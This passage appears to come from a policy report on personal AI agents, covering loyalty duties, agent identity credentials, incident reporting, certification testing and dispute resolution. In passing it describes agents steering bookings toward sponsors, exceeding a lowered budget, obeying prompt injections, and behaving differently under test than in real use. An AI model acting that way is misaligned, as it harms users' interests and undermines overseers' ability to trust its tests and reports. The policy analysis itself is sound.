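A duty of loyalty requires some idea of what the user wants. Goodman notes that shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and that an agent may have to infer how much each matters to its user. If the agent booked the $900 room because it thought she wanted a treat, an investigator might struggle to tell this honest mistake from favoritism. Noam Kolt, whose work Goodman discusses, finds that applying the traditional duty to AI agents is far from straightforward and would require changes to how they are designed and regulated.

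One way around the problem is to define loyalty more narrowly, so that payments to the provider may not affect the agent's choice. For any hotel *h* and the same request:

*P(agent books h | h pays the provider) = P(agent books h | h pays nothing)*

An auditor could test this by varying which hotels pay, as with the washing machines earlier, without knowing what any real user wants. But an agent that chose hotels at random would pass the test, so the law would still need a separate duty of care. That duty could require the agent to obey stated limits and to ask before spending far more than its user normally does.

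The records that the draft requires would only partly help, because they wouldn't include a $280 hotel that the agent never looked up. Goodman adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't yet reliably explain what it did. Regulators could also ask providers to record the payments attached to each option.

Private lawsuits are unlikely to be enough, because users rarely notice steering and each loses little. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want providers to report serious incidents, including unauthorized actions and financial damage, to the FTC. They would limit fiduciary duties to what the agent does with delegated authority, and start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. This would make the duties easier to define, but they might not cover tasks such as hotel booking at first.

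### Waivers and advertising

A person can normally consent to a human agent's conflict of interest, as long as the agent discloses the important facts and deals fairly. The draft AI AGENT Act would not let users give that consent to an AI agent. There is a good case for this rule, because people routinely accept terms they haven't read, and the warning and labels in the experiment with sponsored books had little effect. But someone might knowingly prefer a free agent that favors certain hotels to a neutral one that costs $20 a month, and the rule would take away that choice.

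Under a ban on waivers, she could still have the agent act on unusual preferences. If she told it to consider only one hotel chain because she collects its points, it would be following her directions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would be more flexible about data, allowing uses such as advertising or model training with informed consent.

A duty of loyalty needn't rule out all advertising. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* suggests that an agent could show contextual ads, which don't depend on tracking the user, and perhaps earn affiliate commissions if it didn't put its own interests ahead of the user's. The draft bill may be stricter, because it bans using a user's data for advertising. A request for a hotel in New York is itself data that the provider can link to the user, so the ban, read literally, could cover an ad for a New York hotel shown beside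 the results.

A flat commission per booking would remove the incentive to choose expensive rooms, but the agent might still ignore hotels that paid no commission. The provider could instead pass every commission on to the user and charge her directly for the agent.

Britain went further with investment advice by banning commissions from product providers at the end of 2012. Advisers had to charge their clients openly, and many stopped serving people with small savings. An agent costs much less per customer than a human adviser, so a similar ban on commissions for agents might exclude fewer people.

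## Which institutions would an open agent network need?

A duty of loyalty does little for a user if nobody can trace an agent to its provider, test it or reverse what it did. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to road safety, which depends on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driver training. They propose systems outside the agents themselves that tie an agent's actions to a responsible party, shape how agents deal with others, and detect and undo harm. Today's internet has a rough model for each of these functions.

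| Job | Institution | Nearest model | Where the model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie actions to someone | Issuer of agent credentials | Certificate authorities | They mostly check who controls a web domain |
| Shape interactions | Body that sets names and common rules | Domain-name governance | It doesn't judge whether a service is honest |
| Detect harm | Incident centre | Computer emergency teams | They can warn, but usually can't order a shutdown |
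| Undo harm | Refund and dispute scheme | Card chargebacks | They return money, but not leaked data |

The institutions an agent can rely on depend on where it operates. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company that runs every agent in a system can enforce its own rules. In a marketplace that several organisations join, the operator can require verified identities, signed records, joint tests and a cooling-off period before deals become final. On the open web, nobody can require these measures, so Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unfamiliar agent as untrusted.

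In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. In a marketplace, the company could use the operator's dispute process, but on the open web it would have to rely on the seller's goodwill or a court. Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations and did not cover dealings between two people's personal agents, where the gaps are probably larger.

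### Tying an agent's actions to someone

Chan and colleagues propose verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent. The link needn't be public, just as anyone can read a car's license plate but only some people may look up the owner. An identifier could also show that the same agent cheated three shops, or connect a helper agent to the agent that created it.

People often share their passwords with their agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user's identity. Companies can set this up for their own agents, but a shop has little control over the agents its customers use. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the safe method is also easy.

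The obvious model for issuing credentials to agents is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority that made encrypted websites the norm by giving out certificates free and automatically. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent for agents, and no single party with the standing or funding to create one. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to other agents, so someone running OpenClaw at home is left out.

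The comparison has limits. Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain, which software can do for almost nothing. Checking who answers for an agent may require a passport or a bank account. Certificate authorities also behave well partly because a few browser makers can put them out of business by rejecting their certificates. In 2011, browsers stopped accepting certificates from the Dutch authority DigiNotar after intruders used it to create fake ones for Google and other sites, and DigiNotar went bankrupt. For agents, the big AI companies and card networks would probably have that power, and they could use it against rivals as well as careless issuers.

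Withdrawing a credential is difficult too, because the issuer may not know everyone who relies on it. Credentials that expire after a day would limit a thief to a day's use. If 100 million agents renewed daily, issuers would handle about 1,160 renewals a second, far fewer than the 19,000 registrations a second that the ATI prototype managed. But Reid and colleagues warn that frequent renewal is poorly suited to long-running agents, and an issuer that went offline for a day could stop all the agents that use its credentials.

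### Shaping how agents deal with one another

Agents need unique names, or messages could go to the wrong one. On the web, the nonprofit ICANN coordinates domain names and has contracts with the companies that sell them. Those contracts include a procedure that lets a trademark owner take a domain from an impostor without going to court. A similar procedure could help the real Harbour Street Physiotherapy act against Harbour St Physio, but it wouldn't help the woman's agent judge whether either clinic was any good.

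Chan and colleagues also suggest that websites have separate entrances for agents. If an attack were spreading between agents, a shop could close that entrance and keep serving people. To attract agents, it could allow them more requests there than on its ordinary pages. The researchers warned in 2025 that this offer would lose its appeal once agents could use ordinary pages well, and many now can.

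Some harm comes from honest agents acting in unison. Reid and colleagues imagine an insurer that cuts its price slightly and attracts a crowd of shopping agents. It raises its price to cope with the demand, the agents all move to the next insurer, and the cycle repeats. A compulsory delay between choosing an insurer and switching, or a temporary halt like those on stock exchanges, would dampen these swings. An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through it, but nobody has that position in an open network. Reid and colleagues also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered a halt.

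Escrow requires less coordination because it involves only the two parties and a trusted third party, who holds the payment until the goods arrive. Software can release the money automatically if a reliable digital source confirms delivery, but it would be harder for software to verify that a plumber had fixed a leak.

### Detecting and undoing harm

A developer may never learn what its agent did to someone else's agent, and nobody monitors the agents that people run at home. Chan and colleagues therefore want a place where people and agents can report incidents.

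Computer emergency teams collect reports of hacking, warn possible victims and coordinate repairs. The US government funded the first one in 1988, after the Morris worm had disabled thousands of computers. Containing a failure that spreads among agents would likewise require registries, marketplaces and identity providers to act together, but Reid and colleagues find that these institutions have no forum for doing so.

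Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about incidents. To reduce this problem in US aviation, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports from pilots. Chan and colleagues think confidentiality could help with agents too, though they expect that holding companies accountable will take government action. A reporting centre would also need protection from large numbers of fake reports, perhaps by requiring each report to be linked to a real person.

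The US government has started on this, but its guidance is mostly for AI developers. (Federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting and lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the areas for future work. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and affected parties. It defines a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. A shopping agent hijacked by prompt injection would fall outside that definition. NIST's planned guidance on misuse and malfunction focuses on national security and public safety, so it is unlikely to cover smaller consumer problems such as a wrongly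 booked hotel room.

Card chargebacks are the closest model for undoing harm. A customer disputes a payment, her bank takes the money back from the shop's bank, and the shop can contest the decision. This works because both banks have agreed to the card network's rules. Those rules were written for problems such as fraud and missing goods, so they might need a new category for disputes in which an agent ignored its user's limit.

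Chan and colleagues expect some sellers to resist, since frequent reversals would make demand hard to predict. Easy refunds could also make users and developers careless. One remedy is a deductible. If the woman had to cover the first $50 of any loss, she would still have a reason to set a spending limit, but she would recover $1,150 of the $1,200 she lost to the hotel mistake.

Refunds have a practical advantage over agent identifiers, which are useless until other parties recognise them. A single provider could offer refunds tomorrow.

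### Who should run the registries and standards?

A company can build a registry quickly, but it can also favour its own agents. Chan and colleagues compare this to restaurant reviews, since a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. A foundation can be a neutral owner of a standard, although its largest funders may be the companies it is supposed to restrain. Governments can require participation and pay for services that don't make a profit, but they could also use a registry to watch people or shut out foreign agents. Several overlapping bodies would give users alternatives, but their credentials might not work together.

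By late 2026 the last arrangement was taking shape, mostly without anyone having chosen it.

| Body | What it had done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Launched an agent standards programme and published papers on agent identity | Voluntary |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Published general login standards, with agent-specific proposals such as AID under discussion | Standards and drafts |
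| Linux Foundation | Set up the Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted MCP since 2025 and A2A since August 2026 | In use |
| FIDO Alliance | Started work on agent authentication and payments | In development |
| Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) | Issued guidance on incidents and agent identity | Voluntary |

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) leaves industry to write the standards. The agency holds meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and researches agent identity. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. NIST followed it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). CoSAI, an industry coalition, had already published its *AI Incident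 Response Framework* (2025) and *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

None of this amounts to a common identity system. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect more detailed controls than identity systems currently provide. The US government has no unified way to establish agents' identities across its own agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector*, McConvey (2026) describes more organisations building trust systems, including GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers.

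Ramesh Raskar, who leads MIT's Project NANDA, wants something like ICANN for agents, along with independent trust and reputation services. But he says in Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* that "nine out of 10 paths" lead to corporate control. India's experience with payments partly supports him, because it shows that a few companies can dominate the market even on an open network. Any approved app can use UPI, a payment network run by a nonprofit company, but in 2025 two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled more than 80% of its payments. Even so, customers of a small app can pay customers of a large one, which they couldn't do if each app had its own network.

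A bad standard can also be hard to replace. The protocol that directs traffic between internet providers originally had no way to verify their claims about routes. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube at home and accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues note that providers have still been slow to adopt a safer version, because switching helps little until many others switch.

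An open agent network would probably work best with a small shared system for names and competing organisations to vouch for agents. Names need some central coordination because they have to be unique. Different organisations can judge quality separately, and a clinic that one certifier treats unfairly should be able to take its record to another.

### What can a certificate promise?

A certifier could measure how often an agent exceeds a budget, leaks a private fact, obeys a prompt injection or favours a sponsor. It could also check which tools the agent can use and whether it deletes sensitive data. The certifier can't promise that an agent will never break a rule. Reid and colleagues add that an agent may behave differently in a test than in real use, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

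Even a modest promise takes many tests. If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly:

*3 / n*

A certifier would need about 3,000 tests without any overspending to show that an agent exceeds its budget less than once in 1,000 purchases. These tests would cost about $22,500 at $7.51 each, the average cost of an attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ClawBench. The result would apply only to the kinds of purchase tested, and an attacker would look for other kinds.

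The certificate would soon be out of date. A provider can change an agent's model, instructions or tools overnight, and one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed which products it favoured. The agent's surroundings change too, and Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests when it has few competitors, then faces dozens of rival agents six months later.

A certifier could repeat the full test after every major change and run 100 random tests a week in between. If the failure rate jumped from 0.1% to 3%, the weekly sample would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. Even if the rate stayed at 0.1%, roughly one week in ten would include a failure, so one failure should lead to more tests rather than immediate removal.

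Four full tests a year would cost about $129,000 per agent. That is 1.3 cents per user for a provider with ten million users and $129 per user for a developer with 1,000. Strictly speaking, anyone who adds a new skill to their agent at home would have an untested agent again.

Who pays the certifier matters as much as what it tests. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, but research cited by Chan and colleagues found that the company often didn't check the sites' privacy policies. Sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

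An experiment in India suggests a remedy. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. Agent providers could pay into a similar fund in proportion to their number of users, which would also make testing affordable for small developers.

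### Can an agent be accountable without naming its user?

Requiring every agent to carry its user's name would make it easier to catch cheats, but also to follow someone from a debt adviser to a cancer clinic to a political forum. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and show thieves which agents are worth attacking. However, one person could pose as thousands of people if agents carried no identification.

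An agent can avoid both problems by proving a fact about its user without revealing who she is. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, proposes such a system for showing that an account belongs to a real person. Extended to an agent, it could work like this:

1. The woman shows her identity document to an issuer, such as a bank or post office.
2. The issuer gives her phone a signed credential.
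3. Her agent sends the clinic a mathematical proof that she has a valid credential and has authorised the request. The proof doesn't contain her name.
4. The proof includes a code that stays the same at this clinic but differs everywhere else. The clinic can tell if she sends ten agents, but it can't match her code with a shop's.

With the strictest form of the credential, even the issuer can't trace where a person used it, so a court would have nobody to ask for her name if her agent committed fraud. To let a court identify her, the agent could attach her name in encrypted form. Two separate bodies, such as a court office and a privacy regulator, could each hold half of the key, so that neither could decrypt the name alone.

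US courts already decide when to unmask anonymous people online. Many follow some form of the test in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), which requires someone suing over an anonymous post to try to notify its author, identify the exact words at issue and produce evidence for the claim. The court then balances the author's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case. A similar test for agents would let a shop learn whose agent had defrauded it, but would stop a clinic from unmasking a patient merely because her agent had left a bad review.

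How much an agent should reveal depends on the errand.

| Errand | What the agent should prove | Who could learn the user's name |
|---|---|---|
| Read public prices | Nothing | Nobody |
| Ask a clinic about openings | That a real person sent it | The key holders, on a court's order |
| Buy a washing machine | That it may pay | Her bank and the shop that delivers it |
| Fetch a medical record | Whose record it may see | The clinic |

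Anonymous credentials protect a user's privacy much less when she orders a delivery, because the shop needs her address. They also depend on issuers that will accept everyone. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and a system that accepted only passports would exclude them.

Small developers would do better if the credential certified the user rather than the maker of her software. Someone running OpenClaw could then present the same kind of credential as someone using Muse. A bank might still want evidence that the software is secure, but a restaurant taking a booking shouldn't need it.

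### A public agent and an ombudsman

Krier's guaranteed basic agent would need an institution to provide it. A government department would be a poor choice, because people would want the agent's help in appealing that government's decisions, and few would give the state access to their mail and bank accounts. Legal aid suggests a better arrangement, because it uses public money to pay independent lawyers who may sue the government. An independent fund could likewise pay charities and companies to supply agents that meet a public standard, and users could keep their records on their own devices. Rules against blocking these agents would matter as much as the money, since a free agent is of little use if shops and clinics refuse to deal with it.

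Disputes between agents could go to an ombudsman, a body that settles complaints more cheaply than a court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for customers and funded by financial businesses, and its decision binds the business if the customer accepts it. In the physiotherapy booking, an agents' ombudsman could compare the woman's signed limits with the clinic's receipt. Software could propose a settlement for a $40 dispute, and a person could hear any appeal. A complaint about the treatment itself would need human judgement from the start.

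Businesses would have to take part in resolving disputes. The European Union ran a website for settling online shopping disputes, but closed it in July 2025 because few traders responded to complaints. A registry or payment network could require its members to take part, as card networks do with chargebacks.

An ombudsman would also receive thousands of complaints if agents could file them for free. Since April 2025 the British service has charged claims companies and other professional representatives up to £250 a case, and less if the customer wins. People who file their own complaints still pay nothing. A personal agent fits neither group well, because it acts for one person but can file complaints as easily as a claims company. The ombudsman could charge the agent's provider only when an unusually large share of its complaints failed, which would leave the user free to pursue her $40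 claim.
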